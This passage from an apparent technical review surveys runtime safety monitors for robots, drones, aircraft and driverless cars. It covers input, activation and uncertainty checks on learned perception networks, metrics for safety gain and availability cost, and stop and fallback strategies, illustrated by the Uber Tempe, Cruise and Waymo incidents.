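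Durand, Godary and colleagues (2009) divide the levels differently. In *Inconsistencies Evaluation Mechanisms for an Hybrid Control Architecture with adaptive autonomy*, they added a dedicated observation level to a robot's control architecture to analyse the robot's internal state for inconsistencies. Masson's slides *SMOF* (2016), from the Toulouse laboratory LAAS, list multi-level safety monitoring among the laboratory's doctoral topics.

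*A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author from LAAS, describes a later design with a monitor at each control layer, along with a diagnoser that looks for the cause of a failure. Higher layers work with coarser facts but over longer periods. In the paper's example, a robot has to insert a piece into a machine but drops it. Its sensors are too limited to register the drop, so the low-level skill reports success. The planning layer detects the failure only when the next processing step doesn't work. A monitor therefore shouldn't treat a lower layer's report of success as proof. The team has used a prototype in a robot logistics competition, but the methods at each layer are still mostly separate. Because the robot often can't determine its true situation, it sometimes takes more drastic recovery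 measures than it needs to.

Crestani and colleagues criticised earlier robotics research for developing sophisticated detection techniques without considering how they connect to recovery. The same concern applies to a hierarchy of observations, since a level that gives an earlier warning has little value if the machine can't use the extra time.

### Watching the controller's inputs, its outputs or both

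For a complex controller, especially a learned one, the designer must also decide whether to monitor its inputs, the commands it outputs, or both. Fenn and colleagues compare these options for aircraft, and the main difference is how much the monitor's designer must know about the controller.

Monitoring only the inputs requires the most knowledge, because the monitor needs a rule for which inputs the controller will handle badly. For ordinary software, this may be as simple as a permitted range. For a neural network, developers have to find out which conditions make it perform inadequately, perhaps dim light or heavy rain. Fenn and colleagues warn that this information may come from the network's development, which follows a less rigorous process than the monitor requires. The advantage of monitoring inputs is that the monitor can react before the controller has produced a bad command.

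Monitoring only the outputs requires no knowledge of how the controller works, but the designer must define which outputs are safe. That is often impossible without knowing the situation. For example, the warehouse robot needs about 1.1 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so a command to drive at that speed is fine on an open floor but leads to a collision if a pallet is one metre ahead. A monitor that receives only the command has to accept it in both cases or refuse it in both. If the controller runs on faster hardware than the monitor, it can also deliver commands before the monitor is ready for them.

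A monitor that receives both the command and information about the machine's situation can compare the two. This is the general form of runtime assurance. The designer needs to know how the machine moves and brakes but not how the controller reaches its decisions, so this arrangement suits controllers that nobody can fully analyse. It requires inputs that are trustworthy and from the same moment as the command. A distance reading that is 100 ms old reduces the warehouse robot's margin by 36 cm, as any other 100 ms delay would.

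Controllers commonly clean up or rescale raw data before using it. If the monitor also uses the processed data, an error in the processing reaches both the controller and the monitor. Fenn and colleagues conclude that engineers must then develop the processing to the monitor's own assurance level, which removes some of the savings from separation.

Another option is to give the monitor a separate sensor for conditions known to degrade the controller, such as a light meter for a camera system trained in daylight. The sensor can be very simple, but it covers only conditions that someone has identified. Critics argue that the controller's sensors will always be better than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same data. Sharing data gives the monitor more detailed information but exposes it to the same sensor faults.

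### Fitting a monitor to Volocopter's aircraft

A monitor also has to get its data from a real machine whose hardware and software keep changing. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe a three-year collaboration with Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric multi-rotor aircraft. They used RTLola, a language for writing conditions on streams of sensor data. Software generates the monitor from these conditions.

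The conditions covered several levels of observation. A watchdog checked that a remote-control computer switched to the secondary controller within 200 ms of losing contact with the main one. Another monitor checked the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast over ADS-B against a second type of sensor, because attackers can spoof ADS-B. A third worked out the phase of flight from rotor speeds and other readings. For the geofence, the team computed the distance to each edge of the permitted area and estimated the time until the aircraft would cross it, so the monitor can warn of a breach before it happens.

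Sensors report at different rates, so values that arrive together may describe different moments. The flight-phase monitor therefore calculated how often each condition had held during the last second and compared the results. This smoothing makes a monitor less sensitive to stray readings but slower to detect a real change.

The team used four test environments: recorded flight logs, a simulated aircraft, the real onboard hardware with simulated or replayed data, and test flights. They tested every monitor in at least two of these. The test flights used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kg. The main lesson was that the safety conditions stayed stable while the connection to the aircraft changed at every stage. Log files and live flight data, for example, use different formats. The team therefore put the translation between formats into a separate layer, so engineers could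 adapt it without changing a monitor they had already tested.

During the test flight, the monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station and did not intervene. The project is good evidence that engineers can generate monitors for several levels and run them alongside a real aircraft. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many faults such monitors would catch. The project also had the manufacturer's cooperation. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), which also considers properties at several system levels, stresses that monitors can reach the rest of the system only through suitable interfaces. A finished robot may give the company that buys it no access to plans or raw sensor data, in which case the monitor can use only measurements taken from outside the robot.

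### When the hazard is a closed lane

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

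The invariant for this hazard is that the car does not enter a lane closed to traffic, and to check it a monitor has to observe the closure itself. Distance and speed are not enough. A car in a closed lane can have a hundred metres of clear road ahead, keep below the speed limit and stay well away from every cone. It could satisfy all the invariants about braking distance and still be where workers have no reason to expect traffic.

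Similar incidents in April and May had led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles in June. In one of them, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones. According to The Washington Times (2026), the recall report attributed the incidents to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A monitor that compares the planned path with the closures the software recognises can reject a path that enters one of them, but it needs another source of information to detect a closure the software has missed. The public accounts do not describe the cars' internal monitors, and the recall report predates the November incidents. Those happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

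The other source could be data about the closure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) notes that some of the construction zones in the spring incidents were planned in advance. In principle, a car could receive planned zones as a geofence before it sets off. California already has a comparable mechanism for emergencies. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can send a company an electronic geofence, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

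A geofence can keep cars away from a closure that lasts all night, but it may come too late for one that has just begun, because a car travelling at 105 km/h covers 3.5 km in two minutes. It can also be out of date if a crew moves the cones before anyone updates the map. In a rolling traffic break like the one in San Francisco, the car has to work out from the patrol vehicles' behaviour that it must not pass, and neither a distance sensor nor a map provides that information.

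## Monitoring perception that was learned from data

A distance check is enough when every obstacle calls for the same reaction. Ferreira and colleagues explain why such a simple monitor fails for a car's emergency brake, which should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A monitor that relies on a laser has to stop the car for both, and no simple rule can identify a pedestrian and their distance from raw camera pixels. The monitor therefore has to check whether the learned network's output is trustworthy.

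A perception network's output can be wrong for several reasons. A failing sensor can corrupt the image, or conditions can change, such as when a network trained in clear weather encounters fog. An object may belong to no category in the training data, such as a dog when the network was trained on Cityscapes, which has no dog category. It may also look unlike the rest of its category, such as an overturned truck. Attackers can paint lines on a road that the network classifies as a lane. Networks also make mistakes on images that closely resemble their training data, and these are hard to catch because the input is not unusual.

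### Five ways to check a network

The simplest monitors examine the network's input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They computed four numbers for every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They then fitted a curve to the distribution of each number and marked off the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers is extreme. This catches many sensor faults and changes in the weather before the network produces any output. But a dog in an otherwise normal street scene barely changes the four numbers. An autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild images, is more likely to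 expose unusual content because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

A monitor can also read the network's activations, the values that its artificial neurons pass from layer to layer. In one method, engineers run the training images through the finished network, record the activations of one late layer and group similar patterns. For each group, they store each neuron's lowest and highest values, which together define a box of normal values. In operation, the monitor rejects an output if the activations fall outside all the boxes. This can catch unfamiliar objects and some ordinary mistakes, and it only requires comparing numbers. Choosing the layer is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods do best on different datasets, with no settled guidance on which to use.

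Checks on the output often test whether it is consistent over time. For the warehouse robot, a monitor could match each detected person to the nearest detection in the previous frame, and raise an alarm if someone vanishes and reappears, jumps two metres or turns into a shelf. This would catch mistakes that come and go, whatever their cause, but not a worker whom the network misses in every frame. A simpler check rejects outputs to which the network assigns low confidence, but networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

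Another source of data can expose errors that can't be detected from the network itself. Ferreira and colleagues describe a team that compared a camera network's output with lidar. Suppose the warehouse robot's network labels every pixel as floor, shelf or person. The monitor projects each laser point into the image and reads the label there. If a point lies half a metre above the ground and the label is "floor", the two disagree, and many such disagreements mean that the output is unreliable. This catches both unfamiliar objects and ordinary mistakes, but only when the error concerns geometry, so it can't determine whether an upright shape is a worker or a mannequin.

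Finally, engineers can build the network to output a measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers train many networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave dropout on during operation and run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times. The answer is stable if 19 passes produce "person", but the monitor should reject the answer if 11 produce "person" and nine produce "shelf". In principle this covers every kind of threat, since it tests the answer itself, but 20 passes take 20 times the computation. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that existing approximations are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

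### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers often test these monitors on how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and rejecting that image then stops the machine unnecessarily. The network also gets some familiar images wrong, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept them.

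"Out-of-distribution" is also a vague target for a monitor to detect. When the researchers brightened test photographs by factors of two, three and four, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but the photographs did not become out-of-distribution at any obvious point in that series. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least for images that someone has labelled.

To measure how much the distinction matters, the researchers paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new categories of object, some contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and some contained adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector of them. In the median scenario with new categories, this detector missed more than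 7% of the network's errors, even though new categories should suit it best because the network can't be right about them. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% depends on the mix of test images. A robot that rarely meets anything unfamiliar would make most of its errors on familiar inputs, and the perfect detector would miss nearly all of them.

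The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. The box method caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it was not the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues raised its average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

I find the argument convincing as a rule for testing monitors, but it doesn't make input checks useless.

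Dario and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, added noise and other damage to their runway images. At the strongest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The box monitor, which depends on that network's activations, caught only about one in 17 of those errors. The input monitor caught them all because it rejected every image.

### Hazard removed, hazard left and availability lost

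A monitor that rejects everything is perfectly safe but useless, so a single score isn't enough to evaluate a monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three scores. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost.

Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector processes 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Its monitor rejects 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones.

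- Safety gain: 60/1,000 = 0.06
- Residual hazard: 40/1,000 = 0.04
- Availability cost: 90/1,000 = 0.09

The first two add up to 0.10, the hazard without a monitor. Rejecting everything would reduce the residual hazard to zero and raise the availability cost to 0.90.

Counting images treats all errors as equally dangerous, whether the network misses a person in the robot's path or one behind a fence. The general definitions therefore compare what happens to the whole machine. If S is its expected safety score and M its expected progress on the task, then:

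safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect network) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The two ways of counting can give very different results. In a driving simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare and ten other effects. Counted by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Counted by what happened to the car, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, which lasted up to 220 frames. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. A car that could start driving again after an alarm would lose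 less availability, but at many images per second, even a false-alarm rate that seems small per image can stop the car often.

Safety gain can be negative. In the same paper's example of a drone making an emergency landing, a monitor that wrongly rejects a good landing site may leave the drone with only worse ones.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. One monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The other two were the input monitor, with its four image properties, and the box monitor. The figures in the table are shares of all images.

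| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations (boxes) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, nearly the sum of what each caught alone, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the advantage over chance is small. Most of that advantage comes from the box monitor, which rejected 11% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. The other two did little better than chance on these mostly undamaged images. Comparison with chance is a harsh test for the operating-limits monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its intended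 conditions even where the network happens to be right. Still, the researchers conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. It produces no list of detected objects for a monitor to check, so most failure detectors use its activations or its planned movements. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the activations at each step into a small network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. Several later detectors use it as a baseline.

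SAFE learns from both successful and failed attempts. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failures by combining two checks. One measures how far the current activations x lie from those in the training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training activations and Σ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training data hardly varied. The other check compares successive plans. The model plans a series of movements, but the robot carries out only the first few before the model plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably failing at its task. An occasional change of plan is normal, so the detector averages these differences over time. It raises an alarm when either check passes its threshold.

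The researchers tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each model. They scored it on a scale that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with one model and 0.63 on a cup task with another.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) address a flaw in SAFE's training, which labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the normal beginning. They marked by hand when selected attempts went wrong, trained on three simulated tasks and tested on seven others. Their score is the chance that a detector ranks a failed attempt above a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. The better of their two detectors scored 82% and 83% on two robot models but only 50% on a third, OpenVLA. At the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure.

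The largest of these tests, by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, covered 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Their detector trains only on the part of a failed attempt before the mistake. They measured the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On a real arm, the detector caught 48% for familiar tasks and 26% for new ones, against 25% for a version of SAFE. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, it caught 39%, against 30% for the version of SAFE.

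They also chose alarm thresholds with statistical guarantees on both false alarms and missed failures. The method gave no guarantee in four to seven of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target. When it gave one, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in only 40% to 86% of the runs with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on new attempts resembling those used to set the threshold.

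The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. About 58% of the attempts in these simulations failed, far more than anyone would accept in a warehouse. At that rate, if a detector catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successes, about 81% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% of attempts failed, the same detector's alarms would be correct 14% of the time, or 0.03/(0.03 + 0.19).

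These detectors may also give too little warning. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes at or before the moment the mistake becomes apparent, so an alarm with no time to spare counts as much as one ten seconds ahead, but the warehouse robot needs 1.3 s to react and stop. A failed task is also not necessarily a hazard, as when a robot puts a bowl in the wrong compartment, and a robot can hit someone's hand while completing its task. These detectors are useful for deciding when a robot should pause or ask for help, but they can't replace a check on distance or force.

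### Assuring a monitor that is itself learned

The usual argument for a separate monitor is that it is simple enough to meet the strictest assurance level. Many of the monitors above don't fit this argument, because some are neural networks and even the simple ones take their boxes and thresholds from data. If the monitor and the network learn from the same images, a situation missing from those images can cause both to fail. EASA's initial exclusion of learned components from the two strictest levels would presumably apply to a learned monitor too. The published results are also fragile. Ferreira and colleagues cite a benchmark in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

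One approach is to restrict the operating conditions and check the restrictions with fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The runway system's operating-limits monitor compares six numbers with permitted ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along the approach, with a roll angle of no more than 10 degrees. But such a monitor can check only conditions it has data for. The runway system was also intended for clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather information, so the monitor could not check whether the weather was clear. The rules also do not address mistakes made within the limits, so most of the runway errors remained.

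A monitor can catch some of those mistakes by comparing the network's output with a different kind of sensor, and the comparison can be a simple calculation. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing system that combined several sensors, conventional image processing and an autoencoder. In tests, the monitors stopped the network every time it would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

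A third reply is to accept that detections are imprecise and enlarge them by a proven factor. The overlap between a detected box and the true one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If this overlap is always at least τ, the object can extend beyond any side of the detected box by at most (1 − τ)/τ of the box's width, or of its height for the top and bottom. In the worst case, the detected box covers only a fraction τ of the object and the rest sticks out on one side. With τ = 0.7, the overlap that Dario and colleagues required of a correct detection, (1 − τ)/τ is 0.43. A box that spans 0.6 m at a worker's distance would have to grow by 26 cm on each side, to about 1.1 m.

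The enlargement is easy to program and the geometry is certain, but the minimum overlap is an empirical claim. Engineers can instead set the factor with conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from measured errors. They record how much enlargement each of 999 detected objects would have needed and use the 990th smallest value. The enlarged box will then contain a new detected object with at least 99% probability, under the same conditions as the measurements. Larger boxes make the robot stop more often. Neither method helps when the network misses a worker altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

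## Choosing how the monitor reacts

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a reaction that still works and has time to take effect. Reactions range from showing a message on someone's screen to cutting the power. The milder ones cause little disruption when the alarm is false, but most of them need large parts of the machine to be working. Cutting the power can work even when much of the machine has failed, but it can itself be dangerous. Masson notes that the main reaction available to most monitors is to shut the robot down, which is very conservative and sometimes makes an injury worse.

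### Six reaction levels

The table lists the reactions in order of how deeply they intervene in the machine. The times are for the warehouse robot travelling at 2 m/s.

| Reaction | What must still work | Time | Cost of a false alarm | Faults it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a person | The alarm, the link and an attentive person who can intervene | 1 to 3 s before the person acts | Small at first, but people start to ignore alarms | Slow ones, such as a draining battery |
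| Refuse or correct a command | A monitor placed between controller and motors; the motors and brakes | One control cycle, perhaps 50 ms | A detour or short pause | Bad plans and wrong outputs |
| Reduce speed or function | Speed control and the remaining functions | 0.8 s to slow to 1 m/s | Slower work | Degraded sensors, slippery floors |
| Hand over to a backup | The backup, its sensors and the switch | The switching time plus the backup's own response | A simpler task, or none | Crashes and design errors in the main controller |
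| Safe-stop manoeuvre | Steering, brakes, positioning and enough perception to find a free path | Several seconds or more | The trip ends, and someone may have to fetch the machine | Faults that leave the machine able to drive a short way |
| Brake directly or cut power | The brakes and a circuit that reaches them without the controller | 1.3 s to a standstill | A jolt, a fallen load, a restart by hand | Almost any controller fault, but not failed brakes |

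A report has no effect until a person responds to it. An accident analysis published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. The warehouse robot travels 6 m in three seconds, so reports suit hazards that develop over minutes.

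Refusing a command doesn't necessarily stop the machine. If the motors keep carrying out the last command they accepted, a robot moving at 2 m/s continues at that speed. The designer has to specify what replaces a refused command, such as a lower speed or a full stop. Refusing commands also doesn't help when the controller freezes, because a frozen controller sends no commands to refuse.

Slowing down keeps the machine useful. A robot with a dirty scanner could continue at 1 m/s, a speed that needs only about half the margin. Reducing function can also mean giving work to a person. Masson describes a robot that lowers its autonomy after a failure so that an operator can take over the tasks it can no longer automate.

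A backup controller can do more than stop if the fault has not disabled it too. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail* reports a demonstration by the trucking company Kodiak in which someone cut a cable in a driverless truck. The fallback system detected the interruption, plotted a path onto the shoulder and began to brake. The demonstration shows that this handover is possible on a public road, but one fault chosen by the manufacturer is weak evidence of how the system would handle others.

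The research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) has a software stop that can shut it down gracefully, but only while all the low-level systems work. It also has a direct stop that needs much less. The experimenter holds a trigger, and releasing it cuts power to the drive motor through a relay. The motor's electromagnetic brake engages when it receives no current, so a dead battery or a broken wire would also apply the brake, whereas a brake that needed current to engage would fail in those cases.

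### Actions, interlocks and preconditions

Masson divides a monitor's interventions into safety actions and interlocks. A safety action changes the machine's state to make it safe again, for example by braking a speeding robot until it is back below its warning threshold. An interlock only forbids a change, so the machine stays in the warning state but can't get any closer to the catastrophic one.

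The factory robot from Kuka needs a monitor that can both brake and block a movement. Its arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set speed. If the arm is already out and the platform approaches that speed, the monitor brakes. If the arm is folded and the platform is moving fast, the monitor blocks the arm from extending, and the robot can continue at full speed.

Interlocks are useful when the task takes place in a warning state. Sterela's runway robot has to pass close to the lamps it measures, so a monitor that stopped it or drove it away each time would make the job impossible. Instead, the monitor prevents the robot from turning further towards the lamps. This works only because lamps don't move. A person walking towards the robot would keep getting closer even if its steering were restricted, so for people the monitor stops the robot completely.

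Even a full stop may leave the machine in a warning state. If Sterela's robot halts just outside a prohibited zone, it stays there until someone moves it to a permitted area and restarts it.

Every intervention also has preconditions that must hold for it to work. Blocking the Kuka arm works if the arm is folded, but if the arm is extended, the same command can hold it in that dangerous position. Other preconditions concern what happened just before the intervention. Braking reliably keeps a robot below its speed limit only if the robot has just crossed the warning threshold.

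Some reactions are safe only under a certain precondition. Opening a gripper frees a trapped hand, but if the gripper is holding a heavy crate, the crate falls on whoever stands below. Hard braking is harmless with an empty platform but can throw a tall load forwards. A monitor therefore has to observe the precondition as well as the hazard. If it can't, the designer should choose the reaction that does least harm when the precondition is false.

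### Soft stops followed by hard stops

A soft stop slows the machine smoothly, usually through its normal speed control. In the racing car described in *HALO*, the component that handles soft stops sends a flag to the speed controller, which sets its target speed to zero. The car also has an emergency stop that locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, but its designers consider this very risky at racing speeds and use it only as a last resort.

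A soft stop depends on the controller to carry it out. If the speed controller has crashed, the flag has no effect. If its speed reading is stuck at zero, it may act as though the car has already stopped. A soft stop therefore fails in many of the cases for which engineers add a monitor.

The remedy is to follow a failed soft stop with a hard stop. Masson credits this scheme to Kane and Koopman's *Ride-through for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013). The hard stop must not depend on the controller, and the monitor needs a deadline for deciding that the soft stop has failed.

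The longer the monitor waits for the controller to respond, the larger the margin has to be. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor requests a soft stop and waits half a second, but the controller keeps driving at 2 m/s. In that time the robot and an approaching person get 1.8 m closer, so the margin has to grow from 3.78 m to 5.58 m. Checking early whether the robot has begun to slow down makes more sense than waiting for it to stop, because a check after 0.2 seconds adds only 0.72 m. If the controller might accelerate the robot in the meantime, the margin has to allow for that too.

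Kane and Koopman's other technique, ride-through, tolerates small, brief violations. With a fixed speed threshold, designers often have to set the limit high enough that a brief overshoot doesn't shut the vehicle down. Ride-through allows a tighter limit because such an overshoot no longer triggers a shutdown. On an autonomous utility vehicle, it improved the detection of speeding and shortened the stopping distance after a shutdown, without more false alarms. It suits limits that include a safety margin, such as a speed limit that a robot can exceed by 5% for a moment without hurting anyone. It doesn't suit a rule against contact with workers, because even brief contact is unacceptable.

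### Emergency trajectories computed in advance

A helicopter in fast flight can't just brake, and it probably can't compute a path to a safe state during an emergency. Arora and colleagues, whose work Masson summarises, compute a set of emergency trajectories before the flight, and the safety system picks one when something goes wrong.

This moves the difficult computation to before the flight, when engineers can check that the helicopter is physically able to fly each trajectory. In the air, the safety system only has to find one that is clear of obstacles. The complex planner doesn't have to be certified, but the component that flies the chosen trajectory does, because the safety argument depends on the helicopter following it.

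The library also affects when the monitor must react. As the helicopter flies into a narrow valley, fewer of the stored trajectories remain clear, so the monitor must intervene while it can still select one that leads to safety. For the same reason, the helicopter must fly slowly enough to turn within airspace its sensors have already covered.

### When stopping is dangerous

For the warehouse robot, standing still is usually safe. Designers can easily carry this assumption over to machines and situations where it is false.

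One such situation is a robot pressing a person against a wall. Masson cites a study by Malm and colleagues, who found that most accidents from human-robot interaction involved crushing a person against an object. Shutting the robot down in this position leaves the person trapped and can make the injury worse. It may be better to slacken the arm's joints so that the person can push it away, unless the arm is holding something heavy above them.

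If a monitor cuts the power to a multi-rotor drone at a height of 50 m, the drone hits the ground about three seconds later at over 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is safer for a while, but it drains the battery, so the drone eventually needs somewhere to land. The monitor therefore has to preserve a working way to bring the drone down.

A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind, so the monitor in *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for driverless cars, checks for "stalling", among other hazards. It raises this alarm when the car slows almost to a standstill without a stop signal or similar reason. If the car also has a rule to stop when in doubt, its design needs to specify which rule takes priority.

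In road-vehicle engineering, a minimal risk condition is the state a car should seek when it can't continue its trip. The usual example is standing at the roadside with the hazard lights on. The risk is minimal only relative to what the car can still do, so it may be considerable.

Cruise defined five degraded states for its cars, according to how much driving ability remained after a malfunction. In the first, the malfunction was benign and the car could finish its shift. In the second, a safety system had a tolerable malfunction, and the car could complete its trip under stricter limits and then return for repair. In the third, the car pulled over to the side of the road. In the fourth, it relied on a secondary driving system to slow gradually and avoid places such as intersections. In the fifth, it had lost its primary driving function and stopped quickly in its lane. The cars with the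 most serious malfunctions therefore stopped in the most exposed place, because reaching a safer one requires steering and perception.

The reaction also includes the wait after the stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that a roadside stop may not remain safe as traffic changes, and that the car should leave it as soon as possible. On the hard shoulder, the risk is only slightly above the accepted level, so a remote operator doesn't have to decide the next step at once. If the car has stopped in a lane, the operator must decide whether to move it slowly to the shoulder or leave it there because moving it outside its intended operating conditions is too risky. The reaction then depends on a radio link and an available operator, and a designer who treats the hazard as resolved once the car stops will leave both out of the safety channel.

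### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 70 km/h.

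Uber had designed its software to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking force faster than a set rate. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

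The car covered about 19 m during that second. Afterwards, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design ruled out maximum braking if that would only make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

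Uber had in effect relied on the operator to intervene in place of emergency braking, but the system was not designed to alert her when braking was needed. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. Earlier in the same trip, she had needed three seconds to take control after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have helped, although it was too late to prevent the collision. If the car had immediately decelerated at 7 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. The limit made rides smoother and false alarms less violent, but it would have removed most of the benefit of braking so late. Braking moderately while the software was still checking whether the hazard was real might have been a better compromise.

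The car had a second safety system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which braking command should take priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. For any monitor that acts on the same brakes as the controller, designers have to decide which command takes priority.

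### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 6 m underneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes.

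The pull-over was a safety reaction meant to take the car out of active traffic and into a minimal risk condition after a triggering event. The collision system chose between responses partly by the type of object and which side of the car it had struck. According to Fortune (2024), the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own location.

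None of Cruise's degraded states would have prevented this, because the car wasn't in one just before the crash. Those states describe what the car can still do after a malfunction, but this reaction failed because the software was wrong about the car's surroundings.

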